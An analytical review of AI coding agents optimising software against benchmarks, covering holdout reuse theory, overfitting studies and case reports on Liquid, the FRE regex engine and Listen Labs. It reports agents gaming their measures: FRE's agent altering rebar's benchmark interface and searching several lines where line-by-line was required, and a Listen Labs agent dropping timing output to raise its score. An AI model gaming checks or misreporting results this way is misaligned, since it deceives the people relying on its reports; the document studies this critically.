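Nobody had asked the models to exploit the benchmark, and the task descriptions called for code that worked for any parameters. A search of the source code would find the fast paths, since each one tests for a particular value. The lookup-table kernel contains no such test, so only running it in the held-out mode would reveal the problem. In the benchmark's mode, the compiler copied the new subroutine into the kernel 3 times, which worked well. In the held-out mode, it made 15 copies, which used up the processor's fastest storage.

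Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the held-out configuration was already running at the limit of the memory hardware, and no kernel could have made it much faster. The 30% failure rate is a rough figure because the study used a single type of chip and one run per model and task.

### When fitting one workload is the aim

Some programs have only one workload. The build that Cortés sped up only builds Polaris, so the benchmark is the same as the real use, and the gain does not have to generalise to other inputs. A template engine such as Liquid has to handle templates that nobody has written yet, so it mattered that Lütke called his results there "somewhat overfit".

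Between these extremes, the answer depends on how often the favoured case occurs. The first kernel in the table runs 8.14 times as fast in the favoured case and 0.90 times as fast in the held-out one. If favoured cases took up 95% of a user's old running time and cases like the held-out one took up the rest, the new kernel would be about 5.8 times as fast overall. It would break even if favoured cases took up only 11%. For many users this would be a very good optimisation, even though it fails a holdout test.

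Even in general-purpose code, special cases aren't necessarily a fault. In one cryptographic task, the description listed three possible sizes, and Claude Opus wrote separate code for each and tuned all three equally. Its gain carried over to the held-out size. The harm comes from tuning the measured case and neglecting the rest. Specialisation is reasonable if the other cases still give correct results at an acceptable speed and the common case is likely to stay common.

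### What happens when people reuse a holdout

A holdout benchmark can reveal specialisation, but repeated use makes it less reliable. If a programmer checks the holdout after each run and changes the agent's instructions when the result is poor, the holdout also influences which program is kept.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why this is worse than simply running many tests. If someone fixes *k* candidates in advance and scores each on *n* random examples, the chance that any score is wrong by more than *ε* is at most

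2*k* e^(−2*ε*²*n*)

With 10,000 examples and 1,000 candidates, the chance of any error above 3 percentage points is about 3 in 100,000. But the formula behind this figure requires that the candidates do not depend on the examples, which is no longer true once people choose the next candidate after seeing earlier scores.

The effect can be large. In a prediction contest, a participant who knows nothing about the questions can submit many sets of random yes-or-no answers, then submit the majority vote of the sets that scored slightly above 50%. This vote will score well above 50% on the leaderboard, because each chosen set matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers. It would score about 50% on any other questions.

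Dwork and her co-authors' remedy is to reveal less about the holdout. Their method, Thresholdout, gives the analyst access to the holdout only through an algorithm, which compares each result on the training data with the same result on the holdout. If the two are close, the algorithm confirms that and reveals nothing else. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The analyst can then safely ask a huge number of questions, as long as few of them involve overfitted results.

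Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied the same principle to contest leaderboards. Their rule, in which a lower loss is better and *η* is a margin chosen by the organiser, is short:

```
for each submission:
    if loss(submission) < best − η:
        best = loss(submission), rounded to a multiple of η
    report best
```

If a submission does not beat the best previous score by the margin, the participant gets the old score back and learns only that the submission was not good enough. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows only about 100 reported improvements, however many submissions the participant makes.

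This limits the number of possible feedback sequences. For a given strategy, each sequence leads to one particular next submission. All possible submissions therefore form a limited set that does not depend on the hidden data, so the formula for candidates fixed in advance applies to the whole set.

The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. The worst-case error of the method then used by the contest host Kaggle grows with the square root of *k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Ladder's error by about 1.26 and that of Kaggle's method by 10. A participant can weaken the Ladder's protection by using several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data sufficient to limit the error rises in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem would arise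 if several agents worked separately against one benchmark and pooled their results.

Like the Ladder, the basic optimisation loop updates the record only after an improvement, but it lacks the Ladder's protections because it has no margin and gives the agent the exact score of every attempt. The benchmark had three configurations. Gallego calculated how many random configurations it would need to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the score is inflated by no more than a tenth of its range after ten rounds. It would need about 530 if the agent were told only "better" or "not better" each time, and about 67,000 if the agent were given exact speeds, as the agents were in practice.

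These worst-case guarantees assume that the workloads are a random sample of real use and that the agent learns about them only through the scores. Many software benchmarks meet neither condition. Hiding the scores does little to prevent overfitting if the agent can open the benchmark script and read the inputs. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and agents wrote fast paths for it and passed the holdout test. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the runs, these fast paths disappeared, and the held-out speed of one kernel fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times.

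### How much overfitting occurs in practice

Machine-learning researchers reused the same public test sets for years, which in theory could have badly inflated their results. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They copied the original procedure for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could. Existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

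Recht and his co-authors divided the drop in accuracy between the old and new test images into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the inflation caused by tuning to the old images. The distribution gap arises if the new images are harder, and the remainder is sampling error, which was too small to matter with 10,000 new ImageNet images. Later models lost less than early ones, whereas they should have lost more if adaptivity were the main cause, since researchers had tuned them against the old test set for longer. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while one of the best models of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the progress was real.

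Recent work on AI agents also found little overfitting, under certain conditions. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, sometimes over several hundred attempts. Most tasks had validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and the agents saw only their models' validation scores. Holdout performance closely followed validation performance throughout. The agents did just as well with a one-bit version of the Ladder, which told them only whether a model had beaten the best so far.

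The researchers then gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means necessary. For some tasks, they also made memorising easier. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, show that a program can improve overall even when some of the accepted changes bring no true improvement. Their agent improved a program that classifies types of forest, choosing among up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. One rule kept the best-scoring proposal whenever it beat the current version. It accepted 13 changes per run, and about a fifth of them brought no true improvement, but the final program was still 7.04 percentage points more accurate than the original on new data. A stricter rule, REUSE, which requires more evidence as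 the run goes on, accepted only 3.2 changes per run and improved accuracy by 7.02 points.

The number of edits matters more for code quality than for accuracy. REUSE achieved the same gain with a quarter of the edits, so there were fewer chances to make the code worse. The benefit may be smaller than that ratio suggests, because a strict rule favours edits with large gains, and each of those edits may do more damage if speed and clarity conflict.

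Other results are less reassuring. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran loops modelled on Karpathy's for hundreds of iterations. By iteration 300, the recorded gains were 2.0 to 2.6 times the held-out gains. However, they deliberately chose holdouts that differed from the selection data. In one task, the agent tuned a model on school mathematics, and the held-out tests included science questions. Some of the gap is therefore a distribution gap like the one Recht and his co-authors found, and would exist without any overfitting.

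The evidence suggests that overfitting stays small when the agent selects on thousands of hidden examples, but can be large when it selects on a few visible ones. Speed benchmarks for ordinary software are usually closer to Gallego's three configurations than to a validation set of 50,000 examples, so the ImageNet result gives little reason to expect that overfitting to them will be small.

### Unreadable code as an omitted objective

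A benchmark with unlimited workloads, a perfect sample of real use and no timing noise would eliminate lucky measurements and gains that depend on the benchmark's particular inputs. The loop would still select an obscure program over a clear one that was slightly slower, because the score doesn't include readability. More data about speed reduces overfitting, which is an error in estimating the score, but it cannot correct that omission.

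Holding out further speed tests fails for the same reason, and the second version of `seconds` would pass them. Extra correctness tests could show that the function accepts malformed timestamps, but not how hard it is to understand.

The closest parallel in model training is a missing complexity penalty. Many training methods minimise a sum of two terms:

error on the training data + *λ* × complexity of the model

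The complexity term might be the sum of the squares of the model's parameters, and *λ* sets its weight. Adding such a term is a form of regularisation. The basic optimisation loop minimises running time instead of error and has no complexity term, so *λ* is zero.

But researchers usually add the penalty to reduce error on new data. They try several values of *λ* and keep the one with the lowest error on a validation set. If the penalty doesn't help, they can drop it. Readability has value apart from speed, because people and agents have to change the program later. A team might give up 2% of speed for a much clearer function, but selecting on a speed holdout would always pick the faster version. Because speed measurements can't determine how much clarity is worth, someone has to decide.

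The same difference affects when to stop. In model training, people often stop when error on a validation set begins to rise, which is a sign of overfitting. When a ratcheting run steadily produces faster and more obscure code, speed on a holdout benchmark keeps improving, so it gives no signal to stop.

### Does simpler code generalise better?

If simpler programs were also more likely to keep their speed on new workloads, a speed holdout would give some indirect protection to readability. There is a mathematical reason to expect a link. Bertran and his co-authors use a standard result about methods that can be chosen from a list of *M* descriptions, written before anyone has seen the validation data. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every method on the list has a true error within

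√(ln(2*M*/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of its error on *n* validation examples. There are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so a method that fits in a short description has less room to exploit accidents of the data. The researchers tested this by compressing each agent's strategy into 32 tokens (word fragments) and giving it to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. The fresh agent matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. When the original agent had exploited the validation examples, its advantage did not survive the compression.

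Memorised answers take up space in code too. In the Quran-verse experiment by Askarbekuly and colleagues, Codex's programs, which contained memorised verse numbers, were 387 to 486 lines long, while Claude Code's were 202 to 341. But in the second experiment, without memorisation, Codex's programs identified and split verses in held-out recordings more accurately, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121 for Claude Code's. Claude Code's restraint in the earlier experiment had not made it generalise better. The comparison is only suggestive because each agent had three runs.

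The link between simplicity and generalisation is weak, partly because the formula limits only the gap between the measured result and the true one, not how good either is. A simple program may be equally slow on the benchmark and on everything else.

A short description of an idea can also lead to obscure code. A fresh agent could follow the brief instruction "Compute the seconds directly from the character codes", so this optimisation would pass the compression test, but the code would still contain the unexplained constant 1933008. The test can detect memorised data, but it does not measure how hard the code is to read.

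Finally, code that handles more situations is often longer. Claude Opus needed three separately tuned sections to make its cryptographic kernel fast at every listed size. Deleting the last two lines of the second `seconds` function, along with its `if`, would shorten it, but the function would then give wrong answers for times written like 9:05:00.

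## Reports of individual optimisation runs

Published accounts of two optimisation runs give enough detail to follow what the agent changed, what score it reported and what people found when they checked. The first run sped up Shopify's template engine but drew complaints about the quality of the new code. The second produced a text-search engine whose reported speed turned out to be largely false.

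### Lütke's pull request to Liquid

Liquid is a language for web-page templates. A template is HTML with instructions in it. For example, `{{ product.title }}` prints a value, and tags such as `{% if product.available %}` control what appears on the page. The Liquid engine first parses the template, cutting it into tokens (plain HTML, tags, and values to print) and building a tree of instructions from them. It then renders the page by following the tree and filling in that page's data. Lütke wrote the first version in Ruby in 2005, and hundreds of people have contributed since.

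In March 2026, Lütke set an agent to work on the engine with pi-autoresearch. The agent had a file of instructions and a script that ran the tests and the benchmark, ThemeRunner, which parses and renders a set of sample shop themes. Two days later, according to Willison, the pull request listed 93 commits from about 120 experiments. Ubirata Online reports that the time to parse and render the themes fell 53%, from 7,469 to 3,534 microseconds, and that allocations, the objects Ruby creates in memory, fell from 62,620 to 24,530. All 974 unit tests passed.

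The released engine read templates with StringScanner, a standard Ruby tool for finding patterns in text. In the tokenizer, the agent replaced it with a search for single bytes that is about 40% faster, and this edit alone cut parsing time by about 12%. A second edit finds each tag's name by stepping through the bytes instead of resetting the scanner for each of the benchmark's 878 tags.

The two Ruby functions below are not from Liquid, but they show the difference. Each splits a tag into its name and the rest.

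```ruby
TAG = /\A\{%\s*(\w+)\s*(.*?)\s*%\}\z/m

def parse_tag(token)
  TAG.match(token)&.captures
end
```

```ruby
def parse_tag(token)
  first = 2
  first += 1 while token.getbyte(first) == 32
  last = first
  last += 1 while token.getbyte(last).between?(97, 122)
  [token.byteslice(first, last - first),
   token.byteslice(last, token.bytesize - last - 2).strip]
end
```

Both functions return "if" and "cart.empty" for `{% if cart.empty %}`. The first describes a tag in one line, although the notation takes some learning. The second describes a procedure, and to follow it a reader has to know that 32 is the code for a space and 97 to 122 are the codes for lower-case letters, and keep track of two positions in the text. The second version is also easier to get wrong. It returns "my" for `{% my_tag %}`, where the first returns "my_tag", because the code for an underscore is 95. Both functions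 would pass a test suite that contains no such tag.

Another of the agent's edits stores the text of every whole number from 0 to 999 in advance, so the engine does not have to create it each time a template prints one. This saves 267 allocations per render, out of a total saving of about 38,000. The table is easy to understand, but its strings are "frozen", so code that tries to modify a number's text in place would raise an error for 999 but not for 1,000.

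gu-log's *Simon Willison's Notes* (2026) mentions two more kinds of edit. The agent replaced Ruby's usual `each` loops with `while` loops, which run a little faster but need a counter that a later editor may forget to advance. It also let 90% of calls to filters (functions that transform a value, for example by formatting a price) skip Ruby's general mechanism for passing any number of arguments. The other calls still need that mechanism, so a programmer who changes how filters work has two routes to check.

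None of these edits is very hard to understand on its own, and most of the gains were small. The average commit in Lütke's pull request saved about 0.6% of the original running time.

The gains were uneven, however. *Performance* (cpakman, 2026) gives timings of the unmodified engine from April, in which parsing took 6,426 of 7,983 microseconds, or about 80%. At that share, the tokenizer edit's 12% cut in parsing time would save almost 10% of the total time, nearly a fifth of the whole improvement, if the edit came early in the run. A reviewer, unlike the acceptance rule, could have kept only the few largest edits, giving up some speed to leave most of the engine unchanged.

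The heavy weight on parsing also limits how well the result applies to real sites. An application can parse a template once and render it many times, and faster parsing then helps much less than the benchmark suggests.

### Why a template parser is risky to rewrite

A test suite of 974 tests is large, but Liquid has an unusual number of outside users whose templates depend on how it behaves. In the talk *Theme Systems at Scale*, Shopify engineer Carreiro explains that independent developers write themes for shops, and that a change in the engine must not break them. This applies even to faulty templates. Liquid does not support comparisons inside a printed value, so in its forgiving mode the engine reads `{{ index == "template" }}` as `{{ index }}` and prints the value of `index`. Once themes contain such code, the engine has to preserve this odd result.

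Someone who edits a byte scanner must therefore preserve behaviour that may be undocumented, without the old pattern as a guide. The second `parse_tag` function would turn every tag with an underscore into a different tag, and themes that used those tags would fail.

Developers speeding up Liquid ran into similar trouble before any agent did. According to the list of changes on Ecosyste.ms, version 5.6.0 contains a speed-up to the code that finds printed values and a fix, by the same developer, for how that code handles multibyte characters such as é. Version 5.6.1 introduced the StringScanner tokenizer, also a speed-up, which the agent later removed. The only change in the next release is a rule that a decimal number must start with a digit, which looks like a correction to the new number parser. The agent made many changes that carried this kind of risk in a few days.

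### How programmers received it

Lütke announced the result on 12 March in a message that Shopify reproduces. He described the result as "probably somewhat overfit" but said that it contained "absolutely amazing ideas", and he did not mention readability.

According to Ubirata Online, the developer Josh Moody wrote on 30 March that the code quality was "just bad" and complained that news outlets had repeated the 53% figure without reading the pull request. The quoted remark includes no examples, so the edits are better evidence of how hard the code would be to read.

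Programmers on Hacker News discussed an article that made a similar criticism. One commenter, who had done a lot of performance work, said they avoided even preliminary measurements of some speed-ups because there seemed to be no way to turn them into robust production code. The commenter wrote that people would have to learn that "not every 50% speedup is a good idea to pursue". Another pointed out that the person who submits a change used to be the person who wrote it. In this case, an executive was vouching for code he had mostly not written, so reviewers could not count on him to explain each line.

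Others asked whether the work had needed an agent. A commenter called Denzel thought the edits so basic that a performance engineer would find them within a day or two. Willison guessed in reply that the model had cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Denzel may be right about the techniques, which are standard, but Liquid's release history shows that people had worked on its speed several times without making these gains.

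### Two narrower alternatives

In April two contributors proposed their own speed-ups, both of which used byte scanning. jg-rp (2026), in *Another template tokenizer implementation*, replaced only the tokenizer and timed it against the other versions on a Mac Mini:

| Tokenizer | Iterations per second | Time per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid 5.12.0, the current release | 2,658 | 376 µs |
| Lütke's pull request | 4,567 | 219 µs |
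| jg-rp's pull request | 5,112 | 196 µs |

The new tokenizer does 12% more iterations per second than the agent's. Since tokenising is only the first step of parsing, the difference would be much smaller over the whole engine.

These figures also depend on YJIT, a Ruby feature that translates frequently used code into machine code while the program runs. jg-rp repeated the test with YJIT off and included the tokenizer from Liquid 5.6.0, which split the template with a pattern. Only the new tokenizer beat the 5.6.0 one. Without YJIT, then, the agent's tokenizer would be no improvement on one that Liquid had already replaced.

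Both fast tokenizers use three operations, which fetch a byte, search for a byte and cut out a piece of text. A reader of either one has to follow positions and byte values, as in the second `parse_tag` function. jg-rp had wanted to suggest a more readable design, and the pull request includes its code. That version keeps StringScanner and names three patterns, one for the start of an instruction, one for a printed value and one for a tag. A short loop uses the next two characters to choose among three cases. Someone who knows Liquid's template syntax can check the loop against it almost line by line.

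The readable version was faster than the release but much slower than the byte scanners. The released tokenizer was probably below the speed-clarity frontier, because a simple design could replace it and run faster. The agent's tokenizer may have been below the frontier too, since jg-rp got more speed from the same operations. But choosing between the readable design and a byte scanner means giving up either clarity or speed.

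Comparing jg-rp's work with the agent's is not a fair test of a person against an agent, because jg-rp could study the agent's tokenizer from the start, worked on one part of the engine and did not have to discover that byte scanning was worth trying.

cpakman's draft limits byte scanning to three places in the parser. If the fast code meets something it cannot handle, the old pattern takes over. The draft adds 147 lines overall, and each optimisation is in a separate commit, so a maintainer can undo one and keep the others. On the same theme benchmark, it cut the total time by 12%, a bit more than a fifth of the percentage cut in Lütke's pull request.

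Even the draft of this cautious version had errors at first. Agents reviewing it found three places where the fast code accepted names or numbers that the old patterns treated differently, including tag names with a hyphen, and a fourth problem with null bytes. cpakman fixed them and added 36 tests. According to the description, the old patterns leave "zero risk for edge cases". That is too strong, because the old pattern takes over only if the fast code stops without a result, and in these cases the fast code would have continued with a wrong one.

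The same review found a case where byte scanning was slower. It took 2.8 times as long as a pattern to check whether a name was valid. cpakman therefore kept a pattern for that check, and the pattern was also the clearer choice.

### Whether the code reached users

Maintainers had not merged Lütke's pull request by May 2026, according to Ubirata Online, and two other records are consistent with this. In early April, cpakman measured 60,811 allocations on Liquid's main branch, close to the 62,620 at the start of Lütke's run and far above the 24,530 at its end. In mid-June, the latest version listed on Ecosyste.ms was still 5.12.0, which does not include the pull request. None of these sources explains the delay, so it is not evidence that the maintainers objected to the code's quality.

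It is also unclear how much the edits would have helped Shopify itself. The program that produces its shops' pages is a Ruby application, but Carreiro explains in the talk that it passes some demanding work, such as parsing and rendering a Liquid template, to native extensions, which are compiled code in a faster language. In a second version of the talk, published in June, Carreiro says that Shopify generally uses Rust for these extensions. Shopify's *Liquid performance optimization patterns*, a guide for theme developers, states that "Liquid filtering runs in Rust".

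Production therefore still uses Ruby, but Rust does at least part of the work on templates. It is unclear from these sources whether any of the Ruby code the agent edited runs when a shopper opens a page. A faster Ruby engine would still benefit other projects that use Liquid. Michael Go, a Shopify developer, says there are many, including Jekyll, a program for building websites.

### Luu's regular-expression engine

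A regular expression is a pattern for searching text. For example, `colou?r` matches both "color" and "colour". Luu had an agent build FRE, a program that searches text using such patterns, to see what an unsupervised loop would produce. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran for a month. It was instructed not to overfit, but there were almost no checks on whether it followed that instruction.

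The benchmark was rebar, a fairly comprehensive suite for comparing regular-expression engines, maintained by the programmer Andrew Gallant. The goal was to beat the Rust regex crate, which Luu describes as the fastest general-purpose regex library in existence. The agent took about two weeks to match the crate on rebar, and after another two weeks it reported that FRE was 1.4 times faster.

That figure is a geometric mean over all of rebar's tests, so it gives a rare kind of search as much weight as a common one. Rebar's documentation calls the suite "a biased barometer". Luu had no better weights to offer because Luu knew little about how people use regular expressions.

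As a holdout, Luu chose the benchmarks of ripgrep, a file-search program that Gallant also maintains. FRE was 10 times slower than the Rust library on the tests that finished. On others, its running time grew so fast that it was not reasonable to wait for a result.

Luu then told the agent that a holdout existed, and the agent made its optimisations more general. FRE was then 2.4 times slower than the Rust library on the holdout. But a coding agent had assembled the holdout tests, and some of them made little sense. On the tests that seemed to matter, FRE was still 4 times slower.

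Shortly before publishing, Luu spent about a minute checking the rebar result and found that it was also wrong. The agent had been told to run rebar's tests as rebar runs them, but it had changed the standard interface through which the benchmark calls each engine so that FRE could use shortcuts. With the interface restored, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library rather than 1.4 times faster.

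A few more hours of optimisation produced another reported lead, but it disappeared after another check. This time the agent had, among other things, searched across several lines at once in a test that required a line-by-line search. Luu fixed these problems, let the agent run overnight, and then stopped without checking the last figure.

| Stage | FRE against the Rust library on rebar | On the holdout |
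|---|---|---|
| After a month | 1.4× faster (reported) | 10× slower, or did not finish |
| After the agent learned of the holdout | | 2.4× slower |
| After the interface was restored | 1.5× slower | |
| After a few more hours | 1.28× faster (reported) | |
| After more fixes to the benchmark | 1.4× slower | |
| After another night | 1.5× faster (unchecked) | |

The corrections allow an estimate of how much of the apparent success was benchmark gaming and how much was overfitting. Restoring the interface changed the result from 1.4 times faster to 1.5 times slower, so gaming through the altered interface had inflated FRE's speed by a factor of about 2.1. The remaining difference, between 1.5 times slower on rebar and 2.4 times slower on the holdout, is a factor of 1.6. Overfitting may explain it, or the holdout may contain searches that suit the Rust library better.

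The second factor was probably closer to 7 before the agent knew about the holdout, since FRE was then 10 times slower on the holdout. This estimate assumes that the agent had already changed the interface and that a fair rebar score would have been about the same. The agent kept editing the program throughout, so the measurements come from different versions of it.

Luu warns that all the numbers are more likely than usual to be wrong. Luu aimed to write the post in about half an hour, and brief looks at two benchmarks had turned up a problem in each, which suggested that there were more. The exact ratios therefore deserve little trust. The direction of the errors is more informative, because each problem Luu reports finding in the rebar tests had made FRE look faster than it was.

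Luu does not judge how readable FRE's code is, but sees no reason to use the engine in place of a well-tested library. The follow-up post, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, prints one of the agent's own searches through the code, which lists dozens of function names. One of them, `formal_rebar_url_exact_fixture_uses_certified_execution`, appears to concern a single rebar test about web addresses, but an outsider could not easily guess what the function does. The names suggest that at least some of the code refers to particular benchmark cases, though they don't establish that the rest is obscure.

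### Tuning the same engine to one person's searches

In the follow-up, Luu had an agent optimise FRE on a set of searches that the coding agent Codex had run with ripgrep on one laptop, then tested FRE on a later set. After one pass, FRE was 2% faster than standard ripgrep on the later searches.

A second experiment used FRE's native compiler, which translates a pattern into machine code. Compiling can take several seconds, so ripgrep started each search normally and switched to the compiled version once it was ready. A few simple, long searches ran 2 to 4 times faster. On representative held-out searches that the compiler should help, the gain was about 7%.

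These results are much smaller than the original claim but more believable. The holdout came from the same use as the tuning data, and the agent could not have gained much by memorising patterns, because about 94% of them appeared only once. It had to exploit what the searches had in common, which was that the patterns were long, with a median of 55 characters, and 99.9% of them contained only basic English letters, digits and symbols.

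Luu gives no margin of error for the 2% difference, and timing noise alone could produce it. The tuning may also stop helping if Codex changes how it searches. Luu gives the same warning in this post that the work was quick and the data probably contains mistakes.

How much this approach harms code quality depends on how many people adopt it. Luu expects companies to eventually tune software to individual customers' workloads. If each customer gets a separately tuned version, programmers may need to understand many variants to fix a fault that all of them share.

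### Lost timestamps at Listen Labs

Listen Labs, a company that uses AI moderators to conduct interviews, has a program that predicts from a video which emotions the speaker shows and when. The company's *Autoresearch At Listen* describes a run in which an agent optimised this program against human-labelled examples. The benchmark checked which emotions were present but not when they occurred. The agent removed the timing predictions, and the score rose by a few percentage points.

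Listen Labs calls this a reward hack and says the agent knew the product needed the times. It is also an unmeasured loss, because the program did get better at naming emotions and no test checked for the times. A single test that required a time for each emotion would have blocked the edit.

The company also reports that some code became less readable. Its agents made database queries more than twice as fast, but they sometimes made the code more complex. Engineers then had to reject certain optimisations or clean up the result by hand. The company does not say how often this happened.

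### What case reports leave open

One well-documented run can disprove a general claim. FRE shows that a large benchmark and an instruction not to overfit are not enough to prevent overfitting, and the Liquid run shows that an agent can find large gains in code that people have already tuned. But neither shows how common such results are. People post impressive speed-ups more readily than failed runs, and Shopify's internal channel exists to collect successes. Critics also have reasons to pick particular cases, and Lütke's pull request was already famous when Moody wrote about it.

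Many reports also give a score but describe no further checks. In the thread that BrokenCogs started, one programmer described raising a tool's speed from 86 files per second to 2,000, then added that it had not yet run in production, "so maybe it secretly broke things". The later checks on FRE took a minute or two each and reversed the result, so a report without such checks is weak evidence even about speed.

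These reports offer even less evidence about code quality. None includes quality scores for the code before and after the run, or the time a programmer took to change it. Maintainers had not merged the Liquid edits, so there is no record of how much work the edits would have taken to maintain.

Even if code quality clearly declined, the cause would be uncertain, because careless editing could lower quality without any selection for speed. Distinguishing between these causes would require examining the rejected edits too, or running the same agent on the same program without the acceptance rule. The Liquid run discarded roughly a quarter of its experiments, and the published accounts describe only what worked.

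## Experiments that measure code quality after agents have changed the code

In a few experiments, researchers have scored the code that agents changed, mostly with automated measures of structure.

### Java applications optimised for speed

In *SysLLMatic*, Peng, Gupte and colleagues (2025) built a system that speeds up existing programs, then measured the structure of the code it produced. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on five open-source Java applications of 8,000 to 400,000 lines: BioJava (biological sequences), Fop (PDF documents), PMD (checks on Java source code), GraphChi (large networks) and ZXing (barcodes).

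The system first runs a profiler, which samples what the processor is doing, and then lists up to 50 functions that take the most time. For each function, the model reads the surrounding class (a unit of Java code that groups related functions), picks techniques from a catalogue of 43, such as reusing objects or unrolling loops, and rewrites the class. If the result compiles and passes the tests, the model gets new timings and comments and revises the code once more. The system skips classes that no test reaches.

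The prompts asked for better performance and set no goal for maintainability, but they were not entirely neutral, because one of the catalogue's seven groups of techniques covers structural simplification.

On average, the applications ran 1.54 times as fast. Almost all of that came from BioJava, which ran 3.62 times as fast once the model had spread its work across the processor's cores. The other four averaged about 1.02 times, and none of them got as much as 10% faster. The structural changes followed a different pattern:

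| Application | Files measured | Lines per file | Cyclomatic complexity per function | Functions per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioJava | 10 | +10.5% | 4.38 → 4.47 (+2.1%) | +8.9% |
| Fop | 18 | −7.7% | 2.58 → 2.62 (+1.7%) | +1.8% |
| PMD | 9 | −3.6% | 2.34 → 2.32 (−0.9%) | +1.5% |
| GraphChi | 4 | +15.3% | 1.43 → 1.73 (+21.1%) | +10.8% |
| ZXing | 8 | +15.0% | 5.49 → 5.68 (+3.4%) | +3.9% |

The file counts are the paper's line totals divided by its average file sizes. The largest figure, GraphChi's 21% increase, comes from only four files totalling 288 lines, and amounts to roughly 14 extra decision points if the files are similar. Complexity fell only in PMD.

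Peng and colleagues write in one place that average maintainability decreased, and in another that complexity was largely stable and the overall effect modest. The second description fits the table better. The speed gains also don't seem to explain the added complexity, since BioJava gained by far the most speed with a 2% increase in complexity, while GraphChi gained less than 10% in speed with the largest increase in complexity.

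The system keeps any rewrite that compiles and passes the tests, even one that is slower than the code it replaces. GPT-4.1 was trying to make the code faster, but the system did not select its edits for speed, so the experiment measures how code changes when an agent aims at speed without a ratchet. The experiment also had no comparison run in which GPT-4.1 rewrote the same classes for another purpose, so any rewriting by the model might have had similar effects.

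### What file averages hide

A file's average score can improve while its worst part deteriorates. Suppose a file has nine functions with a complexity of 2 and one with a complexity of 12, for an average of 3.0. An agent adds special cases to the most complex function, raising its complexity to 20, and adds six one-line helper functions with a complexity of 1 each. The average falls to 2.75, even though the most complex function is now much harder to follow.

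The number of functions rose in all five applications, so the averages in the table may understate the change. Multiplying complexity per function by functions per file gives a rough total for each file. For PMD, this total rose by about half a percent, even though average complexity per function fell.

Some damage leaves almost no trace in any of these counts. Peng and colleagues print an example from SciMark2, a set of small scientific programs that they optimised with an earlier model, GPT-4o. The original loop repeatedly replaces each number in a grid with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A simplified version in Python, for a single row, is:

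```python
for j in range(1, n - 1):
    row[j] = (row[j - 1] + row[j + 1]) / 2
```

The model unrolled the loop so that each pass updates two numbers. Leaving out the code for a leftover number, the equivalent change here is:

```python
for j in range(1, n - 2, 2):
    a = (row[j - 1] + row[j + 1]) / 2
    b = (row[j] + row[j + 2]) / 2
    row[j], row[j + 1] = a, b
```

These two loops give different results. Starting from 8, 0, 0, 0, the original produces 8, 4, 2, 0 because it uses the new 4 to calculate the next number. The unrolled loop calculates both numbers before storing either, so it uses the old 0 and produces 8, 4, 0, 0. The Java code in the paper has the same error. SciMark2 checks only that the output is accurate to within a set threshold. Repeated passes may still settle close to the right values, which could be why the tests did not catch the error.

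Peng and colleagues reviewed every output by hand and reported no discrepancies in SciMark2, so they missed this error even though they were looking for errors. Their missing it is better evidence that code quality fell than the single decision point that unrolling adds. Their review did find other faults that had passed the tests. One of 145 small C++ programs had lost its core function, and the optimised PMD gave different results for 2 of the 601 files it analysed.

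### Decay without a speed target

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides a control for the effects of repeated editing alone, because its agents had no speed target or score to beat.

The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent writes a program from a specification. At each later one, it receives new requirements and must extend its own code, without any memory of the earlier session. The tests are hidden from the agent. One problem, for example, starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add support for other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. The specifications describe only how the program should behave, so the agent has to choose the design and then build on it at later checkpoints.

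One of the two measures Orlanski and colleagues track is verbosity, the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. In a 200-line program with 50 duplicated lines and 30 wasteful ones, where 10 lines are both, verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35.

Structural erosion measures how far complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function *f* has a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity and its number of lines:

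mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the search tool starts with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| `search` | 9 | 36 | 54 |
| `report` | 3 | 9 | 9 |

No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. If the agent supports new languages by adding branches to `search`, taking it to a complexity of 12 and 49 lines, the function's mass becomes 84 and erosion rises to 84/109, or 0.77. If the agent instead divides the work between two functions, each with a complexity of 7 and 25 lines, erosion stays at 0. The better design gets the better score, but because of the cut-off, three extra branches in a small program can raise erosion from 0 to 0.77.

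Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5. Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of cases, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase reflects larger programs, but erosion is a share of the total, so it does not rise just because a program grows.

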